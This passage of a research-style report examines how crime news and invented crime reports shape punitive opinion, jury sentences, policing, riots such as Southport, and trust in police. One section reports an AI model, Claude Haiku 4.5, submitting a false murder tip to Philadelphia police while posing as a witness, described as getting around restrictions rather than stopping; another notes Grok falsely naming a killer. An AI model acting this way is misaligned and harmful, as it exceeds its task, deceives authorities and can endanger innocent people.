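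The experiment is some evidence against the idea that coverage makes people punitive by first making them worried. In a preliminary analysis, Gilliam and Iyengar found that sex, income, neighbourhood and past victimisation explained people's fear of crime and concern about it far better than which newscast they watched, yet support for punishment still rose. White viewers also became more likely to blame crime on bad character or upbringing, and those who saw the Black suspect scored 17 points higher on a measure of racial resentment, a much bigger change than the six-point rise in support for punishment. Perhaps the story changed their idea of who commits crime more than their idea of how much crime there is.

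The viewers filled in the questionnaire straight after the newscast, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. A survey of Los Angeles County from about the same time found that people who watched local news every day were 16% more likely to favour punitive measures than people who hardly ever watched. This difference could reflect a lasting effect, but it could also arise because people with punitive views enjoy crime news and so watch local news more often.

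### More concern without more crime in Chile

Chile granted about 100,000 visas to immigrants in 2010 and more than 350,000 in 2017. Ajzenman, Dominguez and Undurraga (2021), in *Immigration, Crime, and Crime (Mis)Perceptions*, examined how this increase affected crime and worries about crime in 101 mostly urban municipalities. They used a government survey that asks people for their opinions and about crimes their household has suffered, so the crime results don't depend on whether victims went to the police.

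Immigrants choose where to live, so a simple comparison of municipalities is misleading. A town with plenty of jobs might attract immigrants and have falling crime for the same reason. The researchers therefore predicted immigration to each municipality using where each nationality already lived in 2008 and how fast people from that country were moving to places other than Chile. If more Peruvians were moving to other countries, the method predicted more Peruvian arrivals in municipalities that already had large Peruvian communities, regardless of local crime or jobs.

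For each 1% rise in the immigrant share of the population, the share of people who named crime as one of the two most important problems rose by 0.18 percentage points, from an average of 36%. People also became more likely to expect to be victims, to fit alarms and window bars, and to organise watches with their neighbours. But immigration had no measurable effect on how many people suffered robbery, burglary, assault or any other crime in the survey.

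This method did not clearly show that people in these places were more likely to say crime was rising. It seems they can become more worried about crime without believing there is more of it.

The evidence that the media caused the worry is weaker. Concern and precautions rose significantly only in municipalities with more local radio stations per person. This result comes from a simpler comparison that doesn't use the predicted immigration figures, and places with many radio stations may differ from others in ways unrelated to radio. Ajzenman and colleagues also matched homicides to news output and found that Chile's main outlets ran more crime stories after a homicide with a foreign suspect than after one with a Chilean suspect. The difference was 1.8 reports over 15 days, against an average of 36. Foreigners were suspects in only 2% of the homicides with a known suspect, so this comparison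 rests on few cases. In the published version, Ajzenman and colleagues call their evidence on local media "suggestive", which seems about right.

Whatever caused the concern, politicians adopted it. Chile's president declared in public that "Gangs in Chile are mostly led by immigrants".

### The evening before a verdict in France

Survey respondents can favour longer sentences without having to impose them, whereas French jurors decide actual sentences and can watch television at home during the trial.

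*No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection* (Philippe and Ouss, 2017) covers France from 2004 to 2010, when three professional judges and nine citizens drawn by lot from the electoral roll heard each of the most serious criminal cases. They voted first on guilt and then, on the same day, on the sentence. Courts set trial dates months ahead, so chance determined whether the main television news on the evening before a verdict included a crime. About 13 million people, a fifth of the country, watched one of the two big 8 p.m. bulletins.

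Philippe and Ouss combined the records of 16,342 cases with the contents of those bulletins. They left out stories about trials and new laws, in case the news was covering matters before the court. Defendants whose verdict came the day after at least one crime story received sentences 86 days longer, on average, than those whose verdict followed an evening without any. That is 2.4% of a typical sentence of around ten years. These courts generally sentence people to whole years, so an average difference of 86 days would arise if about one defendant in four got an extra year.

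The news did not measurably change the number of convictions. That number had less room to change, because an investigating judge had already filtered out weak cases and only about 7% of defendants were acquitted. Jurors may also have taken the news as information about how serious crime is, which has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty.

Several checks support the result. Crime stories broadcast on the evening after the verdict, too late to influence it, had no detectable association with the sentence, although the difference between their effect and that of stories from the evening before was only marginally significant. Stories about unemployment and natural disasters made no difference, so bad news in general was not the cause. Sentences also did not follow the number of crimes in the area. Each story about a miscarriage of justice shortened sentences by about 40 days, but at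 least three-quarters of these stories concerned a single scandal, the wrongful conviction of a group of people for child abuse in Outreau.

The effect on sentences wore off almost at once. Crime news from earlier evenings did not affect them, even when the trial was already under way. Philippe and Ouss also used the interview dates of about 50,000 people in a national survey to study the wider public's sense of safety. People were more likely to say they felt insecure in their neighbourhood on the day after heavier crime coverage, but this effect also faded quickly. This is better evidence that news causes fear than most surveys of media habits provide. The effect's short duration may also explain why many of those surveys found no effect, since a question about how much news someone usually watches can't detect a change that lasts a day or two.

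Professional judges sitting without jurors did not seem to react to crime news. One comparison looked at serious crimes, for which professional judges alone try defendants under 16 and jurors help try older ones. Crime news lengthened sentences for the older group but not for the younger one. This suggests that experience protects judges from being influenced by irrelevant news, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and there were far fewer of these young defendants than adults.

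### When stations stopped covering local crime

The Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative American company, controlled 33 local television stations at the start of 2010 and 117 at the end of 2017. After Sinclair bought a station, the newscasts there contained more national news and less local news, including less coverage of local crime. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi used these purchases to test whether police act differently when stations air fewer stories about crime in their town. They measured coverage using transcripts of almost 300,000 newscasts, which they split into 8.5 million stories.

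Sinclair changed the tone of the news as well as the amount. Its stations mentioned police misconduct less often and were more likely to mention crime together with drugs or immigrants. The new tone reached everyone in a station's broadcast area, but only towns that had appeared in the news before could lose coverage. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi therefore split towns into two groups by how often they were in the news in 2010, and compared the groups within the same broadcast areas. The table shows each group's changes before adjustment for other differences between towns. A violent crime counts as cleared when the police have solved it, usually by arresting someone and sending them for prosecution.

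| Change after Sinclair's arrival | Towns often in the news | Towns seldom in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing in a station's crime stories | −3.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Share of violent crimes cleared | −0.1 points | +2.9 points |

After adjustment, the chance of appearing in a crime story fell by 1.8 percentage points more for towns that were often in the news than for other towns, a difference of about a fifth of the average chance. The share of violent crimes cleared ended up 3.3 percentage points lower in the towns often in the news, or 7.2% of the average rate of 46%. For the median town, which has 69 violent crimes a year, that means about 2.3 fewer solved cases.

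Police in the towns that lost local coverage solved about the same share of violent crimes as before, while the share rose in towns that had never had much coverage. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi suggest that Sinclair's tone encouraged tougher policing everywhere, but that the loss of coverage cancelled this out in the first group. The two groups had followed similar paths for four years before Sinclair's purchases, which supports this explanation. Still, towns that are seldom in the news tend to be smaller, and something else could have helped their police. When the comparison included only towns with fewer than 50,000 people, the gap was almost as large but no longer statistically significant. The gap also shrank over the following years.

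Property crime, such as burglary and theft, is a useful check because there was little coverage of it to lose. Stations had run about one story for every four violent crimes but only three for every thousand property crimes. Clearance rates for property crime did not diverge between the two groups.

Local television news most likely affects detectives' work through the mayor or council. The head of local government usually appoints the police chief and can dismiss them. If voters stop talking about violent crime, the chief has less reason to put officers on it. After Sinclair arrived in an area, Google searches for "crime" fell by 4.7%, while searches for "weather" did not change. In Gallup's surveys, towns that had lost coverage became less likely to have any respondents who called crime the country's most important problem. The gap in clearance rates seemed to come mainly from towns with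 more residents over 55, although the difference between these towns and those with younger populations could be due to chance. People over 55 are 25% more likely than younger people to watch local television news and 50% more likely to attend local political meetings.

Police departments in the towns that lost coverage had no measurable shortage of money or staff. They made relatively more arrests for minor offences such as vandalism and drunkenness, which is consistent with officers moving from one kind of work to another. In Italy, too, the fall in police capital spending followed a fall in crime news. Another possible explanation is that viewers who never hear of a crime don't phone in tips. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi think the effect is too large for that to be the main reason, but they have almost no data on tips.

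### Public opinion over decades

The political scientist Peter Enns argues that Americans' demand for punishment mostly follows real crime. In *Incarceration Nation* (2016), he combined many years of polling questions into a single measure of how punitive the public was. Support for harsh treatment of criminals grew as crime rose from the 1960s onward and declined after crime began to fall in the 1990s. Changes in imprisonment followed these changes in opinion. If Enns is right, misleading coverage can't have moved public opinion very far from the facts for very long.

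This is compatible with the French and American results because they concern different lengths of time. Philippe and Ouss found that the number of crime stories on French television rose and fell with the number of serious crimes from year to year. The two diverged only over shorter periods. A poll repeated every year will therefore mostly pick up real changes in crime, while a jury is exposed to whatever was on television the day before it votes. Gilliam and Iyengar mention that American support for the death penalty rose from about 50% in 1976 to almost 80% in 1996. Hundreds of six-point jumps, each lasting a few days, could easily have occurred during those twenty years without anyone noticing them in the yearly figures.

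A national average can also hide changes in whom people want to punish. In the Los Angeles experiment, the murder story moved white and Black viewers' opinions in opposite directions, so the overall figure alone would have shown a smaller effect, or none.

Americans apparently became less punitive during the long decline in crime, even though most of them kept saying that crime was rising. Enns's explanation relies on news coverage of crime, which rose and fell with crime itself. People may get a sense of how much crime there is around them from the amount of coverage, without being able to say whether crime is going up or down.

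If coverage shapes what people want from police, courts and governments, their opinions would track real crime only as well as the coverage does. Software that writes crime reports regardless of how much crime occurs would weaken that link. Very few invented crimes would be enough to matter in a small town. To matter nationally, they would have to make up a noticeable share of all the crime reports people see, and nobody has shown that they are close to that.

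### If the crime never happened

If the invented murder raised support for punitive measures by six points among the illustrative town's 3,000 believers, as the story with the Black suspect did among white viewers in Los Angeles, about 180 more people would favour a given measure, such as extra patrols. That is under 1% of the town's adults and would change few election results. But it is unusual for even a few dozen residents to demand patrols at a council meeting, and the clearance study suggests that local officials respond to the kind of people who attend.

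The reaction to an invented murder will probably fade sooner than the reaction to a real one. A real murder returns to the news with the funeral, the arrest, the trial and the sentence. Grieving relatives sometimes campaign for years, and a few American laws are named after murdered children. When a murder is invented, there are no parents to testify before a legislature and no trial for reporters to cover, even if the writer makes one up, as the owner of True Crime Case Files did.

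The missing arrest could instead lead people who believe the report to demand more patrols for a while, because they think the killer is still free. A murder with a suspect in custody would give them less reason to do so.

A brief reaction to crime news can have lasting results if someone makes a decision before it fades. Crime news influenced French jurors for about a day, and a defendant sentenced that day could get another year in prison. The jurors would have responded the same way to an invented crime they believed, since the real crimes on the news were also unrelated to their case. A council that votes on its police budget the week after a false report could be influenced similarly, although more people review a budget than a sentence, and they have more time to check the report.

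Police are likely to respond less to coverage of an invented murder than to coverage of a real one, because they know there is no body and have no investigation to staff or case to clear. If the mayor asks about the murder, the chief can say that it did not happen instead of having to show progress. The Sinclair results therefore apply only in part. They suggest that pressure from residents can change how police spend their time, but extra patrols for nervous residents are a more plausible result of an invented murder than extra detectives.

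Fabricated reports differ most from real news in how freely the offender can be chosen. Biased editors can give too much space to murders by immigrants, as Chilean outlets seem to have done, but they need a real murder to report. A person with a language model can invent ten murders in an afternoon, attribute them to any group and add a photograph to each. Some people who believe the stories may riot or flood the police with calls rather than wait for officials to act. Among the rest, the Los Angeles results suggest that such stories would increase hostility towards the group more than support for punishment in general. A politician already campaigning against that group would have little reason to check with the police whether the murders had happened.

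## What have people done after believing a false crime report?

Some people who believe that a crime is happening nearby call the police. Very few go looking for the culprit themselves, but crowds acting on false reports have attacked mosques and hotels, and some have killed people. Software was involved in most of the minor cases and in none of the killings.

### Calls about crimes that were not happening

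In autumn 2025, teenagers began using image generators to add a dishevelled stranger to photographs of the family home, then sending the pictures to their parents, who concluded that an intruder had broken in (WCCB Charlotte, *“AI homeless man prank” is cruel, possibly dangerous and wastes police resources*). The prank led to two 911 calls in Round Rock, Texas, in early October, according to Police1. Nobody was hurt, but the city's police warned that such calls can delay help for people who need it. These parents had better grounds for belief than most readers of an invented crime story, since the picture showed their own house and came from their own child.

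Other callers know that the crime is invented, as in swatting, where someone makes a false emergency call so that heavily armed police rush to an address. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to make their calls believable.

Dispatchers can't wait for confirmation as a reader of a doubtful murder story can, because someone may die in the meantime. The sensible policy is therefore to send officers to almost any plausible call. Better fakes may change the police response less than one would expect, because dispatchers already had to act on crude ones. In September 2023 a caller falsely told Charlotte's police that someone dressed in black was inside Ardrey Kell High School, which has about 3,500 pupils, "shooting everyone" with an automatic weapon. WHQR's *Across North Carolina, school ‘swatting’ hoaxes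 waste time and create terror* (2023) describes the call without any suggestion of AI. However, synthetic speech can disguise a caller's voice and may let one caller ring dozens of schools at once.

In Kannapolis, also in North Carolina, somebody called 911 in May 2026 to report a murder in progress. By the time officers realised that the call was a prank, AI-generated posts had spread the alert across social media, according to Hoodline's *AI Hoax Murder Call Sends Kannapolis Cops On Wild Goose Chase* (2026). The article, which is itself labelled "AI Assisted" and retells a report by the broadcaster Spectrum News, gives no details about who ran the accounts or how many people saw the posts. The only known harm was the waste of officers' time.

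A hoax call like this one sets off real radio traffic, so even a scanner app that transcribed every word correctly could send the whole town an alert about a murder that never happened. Anyone who then looked outside might see police cars, which would seem to confirm the alert.

Police records contain little sign of people calling about machine-fabricated crimes, but such calls would be hard to find there. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) searched its call records for the term "AI", and PSNI's *Generative AI* (2026) reports 63 matches for 2025, up from 48 in 2024. Of the 2025 records, 21 concerned sexual images or sexual blackmail, 13 were mental health calls, and six concerned fraud. None is clearly a report of an invented crime. But the search could find a call only if someone had typed "AI" into the record. A person who calls about a shooting after reading a false alert doesn't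 know that software wrote the alert, so the call handler will log a shooting.

Rumours that people spread themselves also use up police time. Virginia's state police told Axios that they had spent "valuable man-hours" debunking viral crime claims, including one about a mass kidnapper they were not looking for (*Viral TikToks of Virginia kidnappings and serial killer spark panic*). One video had more than a million views. Even a much smaller audience can burden a small force. If one in a hundred of the illustrative town's 3,000 believers rang the police, the force would get 30 calls, possibly within an hour, about a single killing that never happened.

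### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 a language model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about a case listed there. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the model as posing as a person with knowledge of the killing.

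Nobody believed the tip, because no detective saw it. The website's tip system marked it as spam and didn't forward it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it, and then found it in the website's records. In Euronews' *US police criticise Anthropic after Claude AI submits false information* (2026), the police call the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and say they had no sign of unauthorised access to their systems.

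It is unclear why the spam filter flagged this tip, and a more carefully worded one might have got through. Detectives working on an old murder have few leads, so they might spend weeks on a false one. But a filter strict enough to catch every invented tip would also block messages from real witnesses, who may be frightened, vague or anonymous.

Anthropic disclosed the incident along with others and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and gets around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits the Philadelphia tip loosely, since the model had chosen the task itself.

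### Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool, and fatally stabbed three girls. An invented, Muslim-sounding name for the killer spread online, along with a false story that the killer was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before and was on an intelligence watch list.

| Date in 2024 | Events |
|---|---|
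| 29 July, before noon | The attack takes place, and police arrest the attacker at the scene. |
| 29 July, afternoon and evening | The false name appears on X, and Channel3Now publishes it. Merseyside Police announce the arrest of a 17-year-old born in Cardiff. |
| 30 July | Police announce that the name is wrong. In the evening a crowd attacks Southport's mosque and the officers guarding it, and injures more than 50 of them. |
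| 31 July | Disorder breaks out in London, Hartlepool and elsewhere. |
| 1 August | A judge allows the press to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana. |
| 2–5 August | Riots follow in Sunderland, Hull, Liverpool, Middlesbrough and other places. In Rotherham and Tamworth, crowds attack hotels that house asylum seekers. |
| 7 August | Thousands of people turn out to oppose further riots, and few rioters appear. |

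The Independent names Channel3Now as the first site to publish the false name, but X users were already sharing it that afternoon, so the site may well have copied it. Channel3Now put the name in an article that looked like news, which people could link to as proof. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim. Channel3Now later withdrew the story and apologised.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, examined Channel3Now in a February 2026 report on false information after attacks and other crises. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They found that whoever set up the site had used a company that advertised AI-written content as a way to earn "passive income". The income came from advertising networks,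 which pay for visits whether or not the story is true. AI also repackaged articles to make them look more credible, and people seem to have checked very little of what the site published. The institute wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine these payments as part of its work on fraudulent advertising.

This is good evidence about the site's business but weaker evidence about where the false name came from, because a site that runs on AI can still copy a lie that a person made up. The headline of Regent (2026), *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, is more definite than the institute's own wording. The institute wrote only that its evidence "suggests" AI-generated misinformation played a role.

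People also used AI for open incitement. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes AI-generated songs that urged people to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker, and AI images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. The songs weren't crime reports, but they suggested what people who already believed the rumour could do about it.

The police were slow to replace the false name with the true one because forces in England don't normally name suspects before charging them, and courts usually protect the identity of defendants under 18. On 30 July, Merseyside Police could say that the name was wrong but couldn't give the right one. A parliamentary inquiry, which Stockwell quotes, concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The judge who lifted the restriction on 1 August, six days before the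 suspect turned 18, similarly reasoned that keeping his name secret until then would have let people continue making things up.

However, the police had already said on the first evening that the suspect was born in Cardiff, so he could not have first come to Britain by boat in 2023, as the false report claimed. Anyone who saw both the police statement and the false report had enough information to reject the report.

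### How much did the false name contribute?

The best evidence that the name mattered is that the first crowd went to Southport's mosque, although nothing about the attack pointed to it. The people who threw bricks at the mosque must have thought the killer was Muslim, or wanted to blame Muslims whatever the facts were.

But the name was only the most specific version of a wider rumour. Within hours of the attack, people were posting that the killer was a Muslim, a migrant or a refugee, often without naming anyone. Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, counted at least 27 million impressions for such posts by the following day. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so the number of people who saw the posts was much smaller. Most of those posts would have appeared even without Channel3Now.

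The timing also suggests that the false name was not the main cause. Every riot came after the police had said the name was false, and most came after 1 August, when newspapers widely reported the suspect's real name and birthplace. Some rioters may not have seen the corrections or may have refused to believe them. Others probably no longer cared about the details. The real suspect was the son of immigrants from Rwanda, and people already angry about immigration could see that as little different from what the false report had claimed.

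Many people were already angry before Southport. According to a seminar summary by the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST, 2026), data from civil society groups had shown hate incidents and polarisation increasing, but officials rated the risk of public disorder as low. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in 2025 that deprivation, resentment over immigration and falling confidence in the police had all contributed to the disorder.

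Accounts differ on how organised the riots were. Stockwell argues that extremist groups used the rumours to mobilise people and organise anti-Muslim protests. The inspectorate found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned the disorder, and reported that many of those involved were local people with no link to extremist organisations. Both accounts can be right, because a handful of committed people could start a protest without controlling how it developed. Within hours of the killings, a channel on the messaging app Telegram was advertising a time and place for a gathering in Southport, but the people behind it had no control over who came or what happened in Sunderland three days later.

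The effects of foreign interference are even harder to assess. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* notes that there is no agreed framework for measuring what hostile states achieve with digital disinformation. Similarly, researchers can count how often a false name on an advertising-funded website appeared on screens, but not how many people left the house because of it.

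A riot in Dublin eight months earlier gives some idea of what might have happened without the falsehood. In November 2023 a man stabbed three young children and a care worker outside a school there. People online said the suspect was foreign. He was born in Algeria but was an Irish citizen. Within hours crowds were burning buses and looting shops. So a knife attack on children, a suspect with roots abroad and a network of agitators can be enough to start a riot, even without an invented name.

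The false name probably helped cause the first riot and direct it at the mosque. It explains much less about the attacks on hotels in Rotherham and Tamworth, which came five days after the police correction. Releasing the correct name on the first evening might have prevented some of the violence in Southport, but it would have done little about the grievances elsewhere.

Southport is also an imperfect guide to the possible effects of a wholly invented killing. Three children had died, and residents had gathered for a vigil on the evening of the first riot. If software had invented the attack itself, there would have been no vigil for the rioters to follow, and the police could have denied the whole story immediately without risking prejudice to a trial.

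### The Liverpool parade

Ten months after Southport, the same police force faced another false rumour about a real crime. On 26 May 2025 a man drove a car into crowds celebrating Liverpool FC's league title in the city, injuring more than 100 people. Social media users claimed that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell reports that 40% of this speculation came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run to earn money from engagement.

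This time there was no riot. Within about two hours, Merseyside Police announced that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area. No national guidance yet recommended releasing such details.

The announcement may deserve much of the credit for the calm in Liverpool, but the two cases differ in other ways. Nobody died in Liverpool. The suspect was an adult, so the police did not have a child's identity to protect. Most importantly, the facts about the driver gave agitators nothing they could use to stir up anger. Had the driver been an asylum seeker, an equally prompt announcement could have made things worse. The parade is therefore decent evidence that a fast, specific statement can stop a false rumour about a suspect, but it does little to show that speed alone prevents riots.

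The other 60% of the speculation did not come from those accounts. Real people were willing to believe it, or at least repeat it. Cutting off the fake accounts' income would have reduced the number of posts, but most would have remained.

The Turing researchers found AI-related falsehoods in at least 15 major crises around the world since July 2024, starting with Southport. That count includes cases in which nobody was attacked, and some of the falsehoods denied a crime instead of inventing one. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a deepfake that seemed to show a survivor faking his injuries got more than 10 million views. In another of Stockwell's examples, Grok, the chatbot on X, told users that an uninvolved person was the confirmed killer of the American activist Charlie Kirk. Such an accusation is dangerous because an angry person can look up the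 accused person's address.

### Killings that followed invented crimes

Police officers, too, can act on a false report. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles called the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, and said that he had shot his father and was holding the rest of his family hostage. Officers surrounded the address he gave. When Andrew Finch, who lived there and knew nothing about the call, came to the door, an officer shot and killed him. The caller had invented the crime and used his own voice rather than a synthetic one.

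The deadliest series of cases took place in India in 2017 and 2018, when WhatsApp messages warned that gangs of strangers were kidnapping children, some claiming it was to take their organs. Police in several states announced they had found no such gangs. Using news reports, the data-journalism site IndiaSpend counted 33 people killed in 69 mob attacks between January 2017 and early July 2018.

One widely shared video showed two men on a motorcycle snatching a child from a street. It came from a child-safety campaign in Karachi, Pakistan. In the full version, the men bring the child back and hold up a message to parents, but somebody had cut the ending, so the clip looked like proof of a real crime. This deception needed only a simple edit, but an image generator could now produce a similar clip with the viewer's own street in the background.

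The victims were mostly outsiders passing through. In June 2018 a crowd in Assam killed two friends who had been on a trip to a waterfall. On 1 July villagers in Rainpada, Maharashtra, beat five men from a nomadic community to death after one of them reportedly spoke to a child at a market. In Tripura a mob killed Sukanta Chakraborty, whom the state government had hired to go from village to village with a loudspeaker and tell people the rumours were false.

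WhatsApp made the rumours easy to pass on, and forwarded messages came from relatives or neighbours with no trace of who had written them. In July 2018 the company responded by limiting how many chats an Indian user could forward a message to at once. It is hard to establish how many of the deaths would have happened without the app, because rumours about child-snatchers are much older than mobile phones and parents in these villages also heard them by word of mouth. The killings at least show that a crowd can kill over a crime that never happened, even without a sophisticated forgery to convince it.

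### What turned belief into violence

In both Southport and Rainpada, the reported victims were children and the crowd thought the danger was not over. The Indian rumour was about kidnappers who were still at large and could take anyone's child next. In Southport the police had the attacker in custody, so people could treat the danger as continuing only by blaming a whole group for what he had done, and the false name made that easy.

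Both crowds also had targets nearby, a mosque in the town in one case and strangers in the market in the other. The invented murder in Littleton, Colorado, reached a far larger audience than any village rumour, but it had supposedly happened a decade earlier, so viewers had nothing to prevent and nobody to chase. The main recorded reaction is that some of them asked a newspaper about it.

Crowds attacked the kinds of people they already distrusted. Nobody in Rainpada had evidence against the five men except that they were unfamiliar and poor, and nobody in Southport had any against the people inside the mosque. Reliable information came late or from officials the crowds did not believe. People also acted together, so a resident who would never have confronted a stranger alone could join a group that had already formed through a Telegram channel or shouting in a market.

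The Full Fact and Westminster researchers pointed out that one believer is enough for an attack on a building, so the share of people who believe a story is a poor guide to violence. A report that convinces 50 people outside a hotel could do far more harm than one that convinces 3,000 people in a quiet town, who may do no more than lock their doors.

These conditions come from cases that ended badly, so they can't be used to predict violence. The Virginia rumours had most of them, including endangered victims, a culprit at large and a huge audience, but the recorded result was some police work. Mount Vernon Elementary also had them briefly after CrimeRadar's false alert, but the sheriff's office could check the building and tell parents it was safe. Police may be slower to do this in an Indian village, where the nearest station might be an hour away.

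A fabricated report would be most dangerous if it said that the victim was a child and that the culprit was still free and could be found at a particular address. A language model can include all three details in two sentences. Most known machine-fabricated reports have lacked at least one of them, and no crowd is known to have gathered because of the stories about Bridgeton, Livonia or Littleton.

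## What do invented crime stories do to trust in police and local news?

An invented story about a killing may change what people think of the police and the local press, even though most people who believe it won't call the police or join a crowd. They might conclude that officers can't control crime or are hiding it. If they learn that the story was false, they might stop believing reports of any kind. A denial should reassure people who think crime is out of control, but it may make those who expect a cover-up more suspicious.

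### Do people blame the police for the crime they hear about?

People who hear about a lot of crime might think the police are doing a bad job. In Lima, where the news concentrates on crime, residents in 12 focus groups linked following the news to having little trust in the authorities, according to *Media, Fear of Crime, and Authority* (2022). This is weak evidence, because the English diary project suggested that people can be wrong about how the media affect them.

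Sindall and colleagues offered better evidence in 2012 by following national averages across several rounds of the Crime Survey for England and Wales. As Bradford and Myhill summarise the result in *Triggers of change to public confidence in the police*, confidence in the police over the long run tracked only the property crime rate and how much crime people thought there was. Enough invented stories could therefore lower average confidence by making people think there is more crime.

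Jackson and Bradford (2009) came to a different conclusion in *Crime, policing and social order*, which compared two explanations of why people lose confidence in their local police. One is that people expect the police to keep them safe and blame the police when they feel at risk. The other is that people see the police as guardians of social order and lose confidence when order in their neighbourhood seems to be breaking down, even if they have not been robbed.

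In Jackson and Bradford's analysis of roughly 5,000 people's answers to the 2003–04 British Crime Survey, those who worried more about crime rated their local police lower. Each extra unit on the worry scale went with 37.5% higher odds of a worse rating. The link weakened once the researchers accounted for how people saw their neighbourhood. Perceived disorder and doubts about whether neighbours would step in to stop trouble then mattered more than worry about crime. The area's actual crime level made no detectable difference, and the pattern was the same in high-crime and low-crime areas. In a second survey, of 2,844 Londoners, anxiety about long-term social change had at least as strong a direct link to doubts about police effectiveness as worry about crime did.

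*Public confidence in policing* (Jackson and Sunshine, 2007) had found much the same in a rural part of England, and *Does the fear of crime erode public confidence in policing?* (Jackson, Bradford and colleagues, 2009) found it across ten rounds of the British Crime Survey. The same few researchers did most of this work, so the findings are not fully independent. A one-off survey also can't rule out that people who already dislike the police notice more graffiti.

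Bradford and Myhill therefore studied 879 people who answered the survey in early 2010 and again about a year later. Confidence in the police fell among people who came to see more disorder around them and rose among those who came to think their neighbours more likely to step in. Neither becoming a victim nor a change in how likely people thought they were to be burgled or attacked made a detectable difference. Two rounds of answers can't show the order of events within the year, and some of what the survey counts as disorder, such as vandalism, is crime.

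Sindall's result and the panel result may both be right. A panel compares people with one another, so it can miss a change of mood that affects everybody at once. National averages capture that change but can't explain why some residents trust the police and others don't.

An invented killing may raise people's sense of risk, but it doesn't add to the vandalism in their neighbourhood or make their neighbours less helpful. On Jackson and Bradford's evidence, a single false story would do little to convince people that their local police are failing. A scanner app could do more damage with smaller errors, because its daily alerts about fights, drunks and vandalism, some of them misheard, describe the kind of disorder that goes with low confidence in the police. Nobody has tested this.

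Frightened people may keep trusting the authorities. After controlling for disorder, Bradford and Myhill found that people whose sense of risk had grown became slightly more confident in the criminal justice system as a whole. They found this perplexing, and suggest that people who feel threatened may value the system more because they depend on it.

### Suspicions of a cover-up

Police denials work best on people who think the police are honest, and fakes that attack that honesty are already circulating. In August 2024, after the riots that followed the Southport murders, people shared a picture of British police officers kneeling as if in prayer before a group of men in Islamic dress. Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch* traced such a picture to a 15 August post on X and found Chinese influencers using it to suggest that immigrants had overrun Britain. The picture isn't a fabricated crime report,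 since it shows no crime, but it appeals to the belief that officers defer to Muslims, and people who believe this are more likely to doubt police denials.

Full Fact's *An image of policemen kneeling in front of a group of Muslims* concludes that the version it checked was probably made with AI. One officer has an extremely long left foot, and another's leg seems detached from his body. Full Fact had reached the same conclusion the year before, but the picture came back in June 2025 with the caption "Only traitors bow to Invaders". In a separate check, Full Fact recorded another post, with nine kneeling officers, that read "Does this sicken you? Yes or No?"

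Pointing out the long foot may not change many minds. Paul Golding, a co-leader of the far-right group Britain First, captioned the picture "This image reflects current policing strategy perfectly", according to Logically Facts' *Fake photo of British police kneeling before Muslim men is AI generated*. He didn't mention that AI had made it, but his caption would make sense even to people who knew, because it presents the picture as a fair illustration of something they already believe.

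Their belief is usually called "two-tier policing", the accusation that British police treat ethnic minorities and left-wing protesters more gently than white or right-wing ones. In 2024 Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, rejected the accusation, and equality campaigners called such complaints about the riots "racist gaslighting", as reported in The Independent's *Claims of two-tier policing at far-right riots ‘racist gaslighting’, equality campaigners say*. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee examined the police response to the riots and called the claims baseless in 2025.

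For someone who accepts the accusation, a denial carries little information, because they would expect the police to deny the crime whether or not it happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the denial = odds before it × (chance that police would deny a real killing ÷ chance that they would deny an invented one)

In an example with made-up percentages, three residents each think it 50% likely that a reported killing happened. They differ only in what they expect of the police.

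| What the resident expects of the police | They would deny a real killing | They would deny an invented one | Resident's belief in the killing after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Concealment of this kind of crime | 90% | 100% | 47% |
| Concealment, and no interest in silly rumours | 90% | 50% | 64% |

A police denial almost settles the matter for a resident who trusts the police and barely changes the mind of a suspicious one. A third resident, who already thinks the police lie, becomes more convinced that the story is true, and can do so without reasoning badly. If the police normally ignore silly rumours, their decision to deny this one suggests that it may be true. That resident also counts the denial as another police lie, which will affect how they take the next denial.

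Even a frank explanation from police can sound like an admission. During the unrest of August 2024, a large crowd gathered in Birmingham, and a man was badly beaten outside a pub. The next day, a West Midlands Police officer told Sky News that the force had met beforehand with "community leaders", who wanted the community to police the gathering itself. Spiked's *Two-tier policing is not a myth* (2024) responded, "That sounds an awful lot like two-tier policing to me." The article is an opinion piece and offers little evidence of how common that reaction was, but it based its criticism on the officer's own explanation.

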